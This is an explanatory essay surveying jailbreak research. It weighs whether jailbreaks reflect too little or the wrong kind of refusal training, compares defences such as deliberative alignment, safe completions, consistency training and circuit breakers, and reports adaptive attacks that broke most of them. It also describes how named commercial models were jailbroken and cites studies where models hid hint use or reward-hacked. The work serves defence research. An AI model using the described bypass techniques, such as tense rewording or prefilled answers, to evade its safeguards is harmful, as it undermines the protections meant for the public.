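The online essay *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* draws a more general conclusion from these failures. It presents jailbreaks as a case of inner misalignment, in which a model learns a different goal from the one intended but behaves well as long as conditions resemble training.

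The essay considers only clear cases, such as a request for a nerve agent recipe. No rater rewarded a model for answering these, so the training signal was correct. A model that has read much of the internet can tell that people would disapprove of an answer. AI companies also have strong reasons to prevent jailbreaks. Jailbreaks continue anyway, so the writer concludes that models have learned narrow substitutes for the rule against helping people cause serious harm. If capable models easily adopted human values, as some optimists expect, this rule should have been among the easiest to learn.

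One objection is that jailbreaks are ordinary adversarial examples, like the slightly altered pictures that fool image classifiers, and nobody infers from those failures that the classifiers have the wrong values. The essay answers in a footnote that this doesn't fit models that seem to know the rule and break it anyway. The role-play result in *HARC* gives some support to the essay's answer, while the code result gives some support to the objection. But a network doesn't necessarily use every signal that researchers can read from it, so it is a stretch to say that the model knew the request was wrong and chose to answer.

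Readers of the essay raised other objections. One pointed out that someone can have good values and still be fooled. Another said that many jailbreaks invent circumstances in which answering would be right, and that these stories wouldn't work on a model with no moral understanding. This argument can't explain attacks that use meaningless strings. The same reader argued that a language model can play many characters, so a jailbreak may replace a well-behaved assistant with a different one. The writer replied that safety depends on the whole model, including how easily the assistant character loses control of it.

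Millière (2025) makes a related philosophical argument in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*. Many attacks set one norm, such as helpfulness, against another, such as avoiding harm. People can override their first reaction by considering which norm matters more in the situation. Millière argues that current training gives models only shallow dispositions to respond well to particular prompts, and that reasoning models haven't solved the problem. The tests by Zaremba and colleagues partly support this, since longer reasoning hindered human testers but did little to stop an automated attacker.

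How artificial a jailbreak is seems more informative here than whether one exists. A string that a computer found after thousands of steps is weak evidence about a model's values, because almost any neural network can fail on inputs chosen that way. But changing the tense of harmful requests raised the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 1% to 57% in one attempt, and someone who had adopted the rule against helping with such requests would rarely be misled by that change. This suggests that GPT-4o had learned something narrower than the rule, whether or not we call that misalignment. It doesn't show whether more training examples would have broadened what the model learned.

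### Observations that favour one explanation

| Observation | If there is too little training | If it is the wrong kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training on an attack stops that attack | Expected | Expected |
| A model resists an old attack but fails on a simple rewording | Possible, if the data lacked such rewordings | Expected |
| Strengthening the same weight change improves robustness | Expected | Surprising |
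| Adversarial training protects larger classifiers against a modified attack | Expected | Surprising |
| 256 examples of recovery weaken attacks they don't contain | Surprising | Expected |
| A model represents a request as harmful but answers it | Possible | Expected |

Most published jailbreaks and patches fall in the first two rows, so the long record of attacks and fixes has settled little. The fourth row is also weaker than it looks, because the protection measured by Howe and colleagues failed when the attacker moved the string to the start of the input.

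*AttentionSwitch* (2026) adds to the case that refusal training is the wrong kind. It describes a defence that learns to select and rescale some of a model's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. When the researchers trained the defence only on plain harmful requests, it rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, including types absent from its training. When they trained it on three types of harmful input, two of them jailbreaks, it rejected 96.6%. Over-refusal was about 10% in both cases. If the main obstacle were too little variety in the training attacks, the extra types should have helped more. But the attacks tested came from established families, and an attacker who knew how the defence worked might succeed more often.

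The evidence suggests that the wrong kind of training was a larger problem than too little training in the open chat models of 2023 and 2024, though both contributed. The evidence is weaker for newer commercial models, because outside researchers can't compare their weights or vary their training data. A more decisive experiment would vary the amount and kind of data separately, then test each model against attackers who know how the developer trained it. If 100,000 ordinary refusals protected a model against new attacks as well as a few hundred examples of recovery did, the problem would be mostly too little training.

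## Training that changes more than the refusal

If refusal training fails because it is the wrong kind of training, other kinds should do better. Since 2024, researchers have trained models to reason about safety rules, judge their own answers, and ignore misleading framing. They have also used training to remove the internal activity that produces harmful text, and others have filtered the pretraining data. Many of the published gains are large, but most were measured against attacks that weren't designed to defeat the defence being tested.

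### Reasoning about written rules

In ordinary refusal training, a model sees examples of good responses and has to work out the rules behind them. It also has to respond at once, with no time to think about a difficult request. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) blames these two problems for some jailbreaks and over-refusal. The company's method teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. The training has four steps:

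1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. Give a model safety-related prompts together with the relevant rules, and record its reasoning and answers. A reward model that can read the rules filters out the poor ones.
3. Delete the rules from the prompts and fine-tune on the remaining examples, so that the model learns to recall the rules unaided.
4. Apply reinforcement learning, with the same reward model scoring the responses.

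No one has to write the example responses. In one of OpenAI's illustrations, a user disguises a request for help evading the police by encoding it. The model o1 decodes the request in its reasoning, recognises the trick, recalls the relevant rule and refuses. Mismatched generalisation should matter less for such a model, because it can check the decoded request against the rules even if its safety training never covered that encoding.

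OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and other leading models while being more willing to answer harmless prompts. This is evidence that a model can become as robust as o1 without refusing more harmless prompts. But o1 and GPT-4o differed in much more than their safety training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the method's effect. Changing the tense of harmful requests still worked on OpenAI's early reasoning models, though many of the answers were of little use. The method's main drawback is the extra reasoning for each response.

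*STAR-1* (2025) adapts the method for other reasoning models. The researchers wrote policies for eight categories of harm, drawing on AI companies' published usage rules. They had the open model DeepSeek-R1 reason about 41,000 instructions using the matching policies. Fine-tuning on a final set of about 1,000 examples improved safety by an average of 40% across four benchmarks and lowered reasoning ability by an average of 1.1% across five tasks. Such a large gain from so little data suggests that the kind of example matters more than the number of examples.

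*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) covers models that learn this reasoning from a stronger model, and attributes their unsafe behaviour to the base model. If that is right, deliberative alignment adds safer behaviour without removing the base model's unsafe behaviour, which a prompt might still bring back.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

A model can reason carefully and still go wrong if its rules require it to judge the user's intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's o3, which learned to either comply or refuse. The model gave a full technical answer to a question about setting off a pyrotechnic device from a distance, but refused a blunter request for the same information. A user can therefore get such an answer by making the request sound innocent.

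For GPT-5, OpenAI trained the model to consider whether its answer would be safe. During fine-tuning, the model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational details, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one reward model scores the response's helpfulness (h) and another scores its safety (s), both from 0 to 1. The final reward is their product:

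reward = h × s

The invented scores below are for a question that either a hobbyist or a bomber might ask.

| Response | h | s | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full operational detail | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| General explanation | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| General explanation with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

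The model gets no reward for a dangerous answer and little for a bare refusal. But the last row has the highest reward, so a reward calculated as this kind of product can favour a mild violation that makes the response more helpful.

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, and tested both on about 9,000 sensitive prompts from ChatGPT users. The version trained on safe completions gave fewer unsafe answers than the other when the user's intent was unclear, and about as many when it was plainly malicious. On malicious prompts, its safe responses scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, mainly because it offered cautions and alternatives instead of a bare refusal.

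OpenAI had also relaxed its rules to allow general information on some topics the model previously had to refuse, so an automated judge applying the new rules might favour the new training. Ratings from human reviewers who never saw the rules provide a check. On 2,000 prompts, they rated 90% of the new version's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

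The remaining failures were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. An attack success rate would not show this improvement because it counts every unsafe response equally. In the controlled comparison, the new version did slightly worse on malicious requests. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably mild, as we would expect if the reward sometimes favours small violations.

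Safe completions also help when a pharmacist and a poisoner ask about a lethal dose in the same words. The model can explain the danger and the general principles to both. But if the exact dose is the dangerous part, the model withholds it from the pharmacist too.

This training should help against jailbreaks that hide the user's intent, since the model relies less on guessing that intent. The experiments didn't test this, because the prompts came from ordinary use, not from attackers. The model still has to recognise a dangerous answer, and a jailbreak might interfere with that judgement too.

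### The same response with and without the framing

Many jailbreaks surround a request the model would normally refuse with text that changes the response. Consistency training teaches the model to respond as if that text weren't there. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested two versions on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller Gemma models.

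In one version, the researchers record the model's response to the plain request, then fine-tune it to give the same response to the jailbroken request. The other version trains the model's activations at the end of the jailbroken prompt, where the two prompts share the same text, to be close to the original model's activations at the end of the plain prompt. The loss is the squared distance between the two sets of activations, averaged over layers and token positions.

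Irpan and colleagues kept only harmful requests that a model refused when asked plainly but answered when jailbroken. This left 830 to 1,330 training examples, depending on the model. They compared consistency training against DPO on the same pairs and against fine-tuning on responses from an older model. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Training | Attack success (ClearHarm) | Attack success (WildguardTest) | Harmless prompts answered (XSTest) | Harmless prompts answered (WildJailbreak) |
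| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None added | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Consistent outputs | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Consistent activations | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| Older model's responses | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

Training on outputs nearly eliminated successful attacks on ClearHarm, but the model refused about 27% of harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks, up from 2%. The trade-off was better for Gemma 3 27B. Attack success on ClearHarm fell from 76.4% to 11.0%, while the share of jailbreak-like harmless prompts that the model answered fell from 97.1% to 89.4%. The rates for harmless prompts are imprecise because the two test sets contained only 86 and 105 prompts.

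The researchers added no harmless examples to the training data, and they expect that adding some would reduce over-refusal. In experiments by Gupta and colleagues, adding harmless examples did reduce over-refusal, but the models lost some robustness.

Consistency training on outputs amounted to refusal training with the model's own refusals, because the researchers kept only requests that the model had refused. On Gemini, training with refusals from an older model gave much of the same protection and led to fewer refusals of harmless requests. The practical advantage of consistency training is that a developer who changes how a model responds to plain requests can generate new training targets without rewriting a dataset.

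The activation version is a more distinct kind of training. It generally caused little over-refusal, but it protected Gemini much less than training on outputs did. The two versions change a model in different ways, since training on outputs moved the activations for plain and altered prompts further apart in one experiment.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average across two open models, the output version of consistency training eliminated the benefit an attacker gets from supplying the opening of a harmful response. Using only jailbreaks as training data for this version also reduced sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user's opinions, which is evidence that the models learned something broader than how to refuse one type of prompt. But activation-based versions made one Gemma model respond worse to repeated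 rejection by a user and refuse fewer harmful requests.

Consistency training is only useful if the behaviour it spreads is good. If a model answers 5% of plain harmful requests and the developer doesn't remove those cases, consistency training will teach the model to answer them under other framings too. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven consistency methods on 108 models deliberately trained to misbehave. The training usually reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, but all seven methods increased sycophancy more often than they reduced it.

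Training on outputs can also hide a problem. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave two open models multiple-choice questions with hints towards a wrong answer. After output training, the models were less likely to mention a hint when it still changed their answer. A developer who monitors a model's reasoning for signs of a jailbreak could lose useful evidence in the same way.

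Their alternative compares how often the model gives the suggested answer with and without the hint. If the rates are 40% and 5%, training pushes the 40% towards 5% but leaves the model free to mention the hint. This largely preserved those mentions and needed only 64 questions, compared with 2,048 for output training. But the researchers had to sample 128 responses to each version of each question, or 16,384 in all. They measured sycophancy, so the benefit for jailbreaks remains untested.

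### Disrupting the activity behind harmful text

Many different jailbreaks can lead to the same harmful answer, so in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) train against the internal activity that produces the answer, without having to anticipate every prompt. They use one dataset of harmful responses and another of ordinary conversations, harmless prompts and, for models that already refuse, extra refusals.

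For harmful text, the training penalises similarity between the new model's activations and the original model's:

penalty = max(0, cosine similarity between new and original activations)

The cosine similarity is 1 when the two models' activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Lowering it to 0 disrupts whatever the original model used to continue the harmful answer, and the new model may refuse or produce nonsense. A second penalty keeps the new model's activations on ordinary text close to the original model's. Training starts with all the weight on disrupting harmful text and ends with equal weight on the two goals.

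The table shows average attack success over direct requests and nine attacks, along with a score out of 10 for ordinary conversation.

| Model | Average attack success | Conversation score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 38.1% | 8.05 |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 3.8% | 8.00 |
| Mistral 7B, original | 76.7% | 7.60 |
| Mistral 7B, adversarial training | 31.7% | 6.00 |
| Mistral 7B, circuit breakers | 9.8% | 7.53 |

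Circuit breakers appeared to protect models better than adversarial training, with a much smaller loss of ordinary performance. The conversation score doesn't measure over-refusal, though. The researchers included XSTest, a standard over-refusal test, in their training data, so a good result on it would be weak evidence that the model answers other harmless prompts.

Latent adversarial training also works on activations, but it still uses an attacker during training. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) pairs each harmful prompt with a harmful answer and a refusal. At each step, an automated attacker makes small changes to the model's activations to make the harmful answer more likely. The developer then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses despite those changes. The developer limits the size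 of the changes so that refusing remains possible, and trains on ordinary conversations to help preserve the model's other abilities.

These are the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct:

| Attack | Original | More refusal training | With latent adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewriting by another language model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Opening of a harmful answer supplied | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
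| Added string | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples plus an added string | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

More refusal training helped against three of these attacks but made the model more vulnerable to rewriting. Latent adversarial training made all four attacks less successful. It used about nine times as much compute as the refusal training, while in the same study the adversarial training behind the R2D2 model used more than 6,500 times as much. Latent adversarial training lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 63.8% to 61.3%, but the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests written in the style of harmful ones.

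Latent adversarial training may not account for all of the improvement, because the researchers combined it with a similar method that perturbs the model's numerical representation of the input. On Llama 2 7B, that method alone reduced the success rates of five attacks from 8.2–27.7% to 0–4.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues also found through manual testing that some prompts could still jailbreak their most robust Llama 3 model.

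Both methods weakened a wide range of attacks without training on those attacks' prompts. Like the recovery examples of Qi and colleagues, these results support the view that the weakness came from the kind of training used. But neither study tested attacks redesigned to get around its defence.

### Removing an ability before training begins

All these methods start with a model that has already learned dangerous material. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research suggesting that fine-tuning mostly suppresses such knowledge without removing it. Someone who has the weights can try to undo the suppression with more fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead proposes building tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models by filtering dangerous documents out of the pretraining data, so the models never learn from them.

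Suppose a dangerous procedure has 20 steps, each with ten plausible options, and nobody can work out the right option from general knowledge. A model trained to refuse may still know every step. If it answers only one request in a million, a jailbreak has to make it answer more often. A model that never learned the procedure has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of guessing every step correctly, even if it never refuses.

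Wolf and colleagues picture a model as two writers, one of them harmful. Refusal training makes the harmful writer less likely to appear, while filtering the training data removes the facts that writer would need. A prompt that supplied the missing facts could still get a correct answer, but the attacker would have to know them already. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this reasoning as the motivation for building models that resist malicious fine-tuning, since no attack can extract knowledge that a model doesn't have.

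The protection is only as complete as the filter. A dangerous fact may survive in a document that looks harmless. A capable model may also work out missing steps from ordinary science, or could look them up if it has a search tool. If a developer later discovers that the filter missed something, starting again means repeating the most expensive stage of training.

Like over-refusal, filtering can also deny help to legitimate users. If vaccine researchers need the same facts as weapon makers, a model trained without those facts can't help either group. Filtering does little to prevent harms that require little specialised knowledge, such as threats or fraudulent letters, because a model that can write a normal letter can also write a threatening one.

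Developers can instead try to remove knowledge after pretraining, which researchers call unlearning. A model that has stopped giving the forbidden answers may still have the knowledge, so a better test is how quickly it relearns the material from a few examples. Fast relearning suggests that much of the knowledge was still there. Sheshadri and colleagues found that latent adversarial training made relearning substantially slower but didn't prevent it.

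### What happened when attackers adapted

Attackers can study a published defence before they attack it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

For four of the defences, the results before and after were:

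| Defence | Earlier attack success | Adaptive attack success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Circuit breakers | 3.8% or 9.8%, depending on the model | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign (fine-tuning) | 2% | 96% |
| Spotlighting (added instructions) | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (added instructions) | as low as 1% | above 95% |

The earlier rates for circuit breakers are the averages that Zou and colleagues reported. Both teams used HarmBench requests, but their tests otherwise differed, so the size of the increase is approximate.

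The adaptive attacks also succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds an optimised instruction to the prompt, and every time against StruQ, another fine-tuning defence. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against three classifiers and 71% of the time against a fourth. The last two defences look for manipulation using information hidden from the attacker. Attacks on one, MELON, succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with that knowledge. Attacks on the other, Data Sentinel, succeeded every time.

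Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so errors by an automated judge can't explain the results. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On the scenarios used to compare people with an automated attack, at least one person succeeded every time, while the automated attack succeeded 69% of the time. A failed automated attack is therefore limited evidence that a defence works.

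Of the 12 defences, only circuit breakers and RPO were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, and the other ten mostly dealt with prompt injection. The study didn't test deliberative alignment, safe completions, consistency training, latent adversarial training or pretraining filters, so among the methods discussed here, it directly overturns only the evidence for circuit breakers. That failure still matters for the other methods, because circuit breakers had also done well against many attacks not used in their training.

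The study allowed attackers a large amount of compute and didn't measure how much they needed. A success rate of 100% shows that a defence doesn't prevent jailbreaks, which is relevant to the existence ceiling. It doesn't establish a cost ceiling, because the defence might still have made each jailbreak take a hundred times more compute. Nasr and colleagues deliberately didn't consider how much compute an attack needs. In their view, a defence that can be broken with a day's work on ordinary hardware isn't secure in the way good encryption is.

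In image recognition, adversarial training has produced meaningful robustness only when it generates new attacks against the current model, and then only against the kinds of attack included in training. OpenAI's GPT-Red project applies this approach to language models, though mostly for prompt injection.

### Whether robustness research is making progress

Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of work on such attacks may produce no meaningful progress. They point out that researchers have struggled for years with the much simpler problem of stopping tiny changes to an image from fooling a classifier. There, a rule can limit how much each pixel changes, and an attack succeeds when the classifier gives the wrong label. A jailbreak, by contrast, can be any text, and there is no formal definition of a harmful answer.

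Both defences and tests are hard to assess. A trivial attack might ask the model to repeat harmful text the user supplied, which reveals no new weakness. A defence can score perfectly by blocking every output that the test's judge would call unsafe, even if the judge is often wrong. Companies also patch their models without announcing it, so a researcher who repeats an experiment may be testing a different system.

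In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues independently reached a similar diagnosis but are more hopeful about a remedy. They want researchers to divide the problem into measurable parts, use open models that don't change, and share benchmarks and leaderboards. Each benchmark should test one kind of harm. Some current ones count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure of robustness, even for models whose developers never trained them to avoid it, so a low score may reflect a difference in policy rather than a successful attack.

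Their account of measurement also explains why progress is hard to see. Attacks give a lower bound on a model's vulnerability, and a mathematical certificate can give an upper bound. Research on image classifiers has both, though often with a large gap between them. Certificates don't scale well to large language models, so researchers mostly have only attacks. When attacks succeed less often, the model may have improved, or the attacks may have been too weak.

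The expert time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold, which suggests that Rando and colleagues' warning is too pessimistic, at least for this type of harm. AISI measured the attacker's effort for one clearly defined danger, which is close to what Schwinn and colleagues recommend. However, outside researchers can't easily repeat the measurement because it depends on the skill of particular testers and on access to commercial systems.

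A leaderboard has to give every defence the same test, but Nasr and colleagues found that fixed tests can make weak defences look strong. They adapted their attacks to each defence instead, and warn that the resulting success rates aren't necessarily comparable. One compromise would be to standardise the attackers' budget, their access to the model and the definition of success, but let them choose their attacks. Researchers could then compare how much effort each defence withstands, although the results would still depend on the attackers' skill.

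## How hard the best-defended models are to jailbreak

The best-defended models are commercial systems. Their developers train them to refuse, and also run classifiers, monitor conversations and ban accounts. Outside testers attack all these safeguards at once, so their results show how hard it is to jailbreak the whole system.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, summarised two years of the institute's work. The institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems answered forbidden questions about as accurately as a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

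The 40-fold rise in the time experts needed to jailbreak models for biological misuse comes from two tests. The first took 10 minutes because a public attack still worked. The second took more than seven hours, and the tester had to invent a new attack.

The comparison is therefore between reusing an attack and inventing one, since the 10 minutes don't include the time someone spent finding the public attack. The change still matters because far more people can copy an attack than invent one. AISI expects a novice would have needed much longer than seven hours.

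Xander Davies, who works on these tests at AISI, calls attack time a rough measure. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) gave typical times for other comparisons.

| Comparison | Easier target | Harder target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, different subjects | 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) |
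| Recent models from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

A developer may therefore accurately report that a model is very robust when tested on biological requests, even if a user gets it to produce something offensive on the day it is released.

In a public competition in which people attacked many models, more capable models tended to be slightly more robust to jailbreaks. AISI compared each model's robustness with its score on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, and found that differences in GPQA score accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Some researchers had expected jailbreaks to become harder as models became more capable, because a capable model would understand what an attacker was doing.

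AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort developers put into building, testing and deploying defences. The low R² doesn't establish this, because the comparison includes no measure of effort. The second row of the table is better evidence, because the model was equally capable in both tests, but the attack took about 30 times as long on the subject its developer had worked hardest to protect. But effort may not explain the whole difference. AISI points out that a subject with few harmless uses may be easier to defend, because the developer can block more requests without inconveniencing legitimate users.

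### The same attacks on four models

AISI doesn't name the systems in these comparisons, but FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, names the ones it tests in a public ranking launched in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe a toolkit of 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, that can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 combinations chosen at random and 500 chosen with expert guidance.

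The harmful requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area. It succeeded on a request if the response complied, addressed the attacker's actual goal, and covered specific points on a checklist.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert-guided attacks | Cost of finding one by random search |
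| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

A skilled attacker would spend less than these amounts to jailbreak the two weaker models. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert-guided attacks were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 2%. An expert would need only one or two attempts on average to find a universal attack.

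The search found nothing, so the $14,000 is a statistical lower bound. An attacker using the same toolkit might have to spend far more, or might never succeed. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, warns that the amounts measure how hard an attack is to find with its tools and aren't market prices. Other ways of estimating the cost changed the amounts but not the ranking.

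Like AISI, FAR.AI found that biology was unusually well defended. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5, which did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four areas. Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, said in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that biology is better defended partly because developers started there, and partly because the line between harmless and dangerous requests is clearer than in chemistry.

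Timm and colleagues argue that developers of the less well-defended models could close the gap with defences that competitors have already publicly described and deployed. If so, the jailbreaks of Grok and Gemini are evidence of too little investment in safeguards, and only weak evidence of a ceiling on refusal training.

The two zeros don't show whether the newer models are any better than the previous ones from the same companies, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which also had no universal jailbreaks in this test. FAR.AI designed the test as a minimum standard and left out attacks that adapt to the target's answers, though these attacks are often the most powerful.

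AISI's testers did use such attacks on GPT-5.6 and, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. Some of these jailbreaks kept working throughout long tasks such as developing software exploits, apparently without making the model less capable. OpenAI worked to block each reported jailbreak before release, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

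The testers had help that a real attacker wouldn't have. OpenAI let them see the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and each classifier's result as they worked. They would probably have needed longer without it. Gleave estimates that a determined expert would need weeks to jailbreak OpenAI's or Anthropic's best systems.

### The dispute over Fable 5

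Before Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, the company, the US government, AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. Anthropic said none of them had found a universal jailbreak. When one of Fable 5's classifiers blocks a request, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead. Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, although the underlying model was much better at these tasks.

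Soon after Fable 5's release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator made the first public claim of a jailbreak, posting screenshots of answers about explosives, chemistry and cybersecurity (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*). Anthropic replied that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information. It also said that people can coax nearly any language model past its refusals, but that the separate classifiers still work when this happens.

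A second report had much larger consequences. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials about it on June 12, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. The government imposed export controls the same day, barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

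The government's public case was brief. Officials believed the bypass created a cybersecurity risk, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that they had not disclosed the order itself. WIRED reported that officials demanded that Anthropic block jailbreaks of the model. Anthropic's own description of the technology partly supports their concern about the risk. The company says Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same underlying model, so only its safeguards keep that ability from the public.

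Anthropic answered that the bypass was narrow and gave an attacker nothing new. It said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The company argued that if every developer had to recall models over narrow jailbreaks, nearly all new releases would halt.

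WIRED's account suggests that officials objected to any bypass, while Anthropic objected only to one that helps an attacker do something new. Anthropic's draft severity scale follows the company's standard, giving the lowest rating to a jailbreak that takes the user no further than existing tools, however easily it works. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. This jailbreak would have been severe before anyone else could find Log4Shell, but would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

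This is a sensible way to measure immediate harm. But Anthropic drafted the scale with partner companies after the dispute began, and it also ran the tests that found the bypass harmless. A minor bypass may also reveal a weakness that someone later uses for something worse. The draft scale partly accounts for this by letting assessors raise a rating when several jailbreaks work together.

In response, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the reported behaviour. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, and that the answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also caused more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic also says that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

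The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day, under what *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called "a fragile truce". Officials had accepted a system that still let through a small share of jailbreak attempts using one known technique.

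False alarms also occurred outside programming. When Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the system treated this as a biology question and passed it to Opus. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that reduced such switches by about 85% in the company's tests. If the updated classifiers still catch as many dangerous requests, most of the earlier false alarms were avoidable, and the system was far from an over-refusal ceiling in biology.

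For the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, the highest of the five levels on its scale. Less serious jailbreaks may still exist. We can't infer from the tests of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 how robust the companies' newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, are.

### Why a robust system may contain a weak model

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts to jailbreak a system. Refusal training alone would stop 90% of them, and a classifier alone would stop 95%. If the two fail independently, 100 attempts get past refusal training and the classifier misses 5% of those, so 5 succeed. If every attempt that gets past the classifier also gets past refusal training, 50 succeed.

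You can't tell from 5 successes in 1,000 attempts how much the refusal training contributed, because a classifier that stopped 99.5% of attempts would give the same result with a model that never refused. AISI credits the rise in jailbreaking time from 10 minutes to seven hours to better safety training, new monitoring, and faster discovery and repair of jailbreaks, but its timings don't separate their effects.

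OpenAI provides some of the missing information by also testing its models without the other safeguards. The table compares GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol on these tests.

| Test of the model alone | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe responses, severe biological requests | 95.8% | 94.3% |
| Safe responses, biological requests with both harmful and legitimate uses | 92.6% | 91.1% |
| Harmless biological requests not refused | 91.7% | 98.9% |
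| Cybersecurity safety score, prompts from real use | 92.8% | 98.1% |

In biology, the new model was slightly less safe but refused far fewer harmless requests. It was safer in cybersecurity. On OpenAI's test of jailbreaks that adapt over a conversation, it did about as well as GPT-5.5, though OpenAI is still revising the test and treats its results as only a rough guide. The cybersecurity safeguards around the model blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, so most of the progress in resisting cyber jailbreaks probably came from outside the model.

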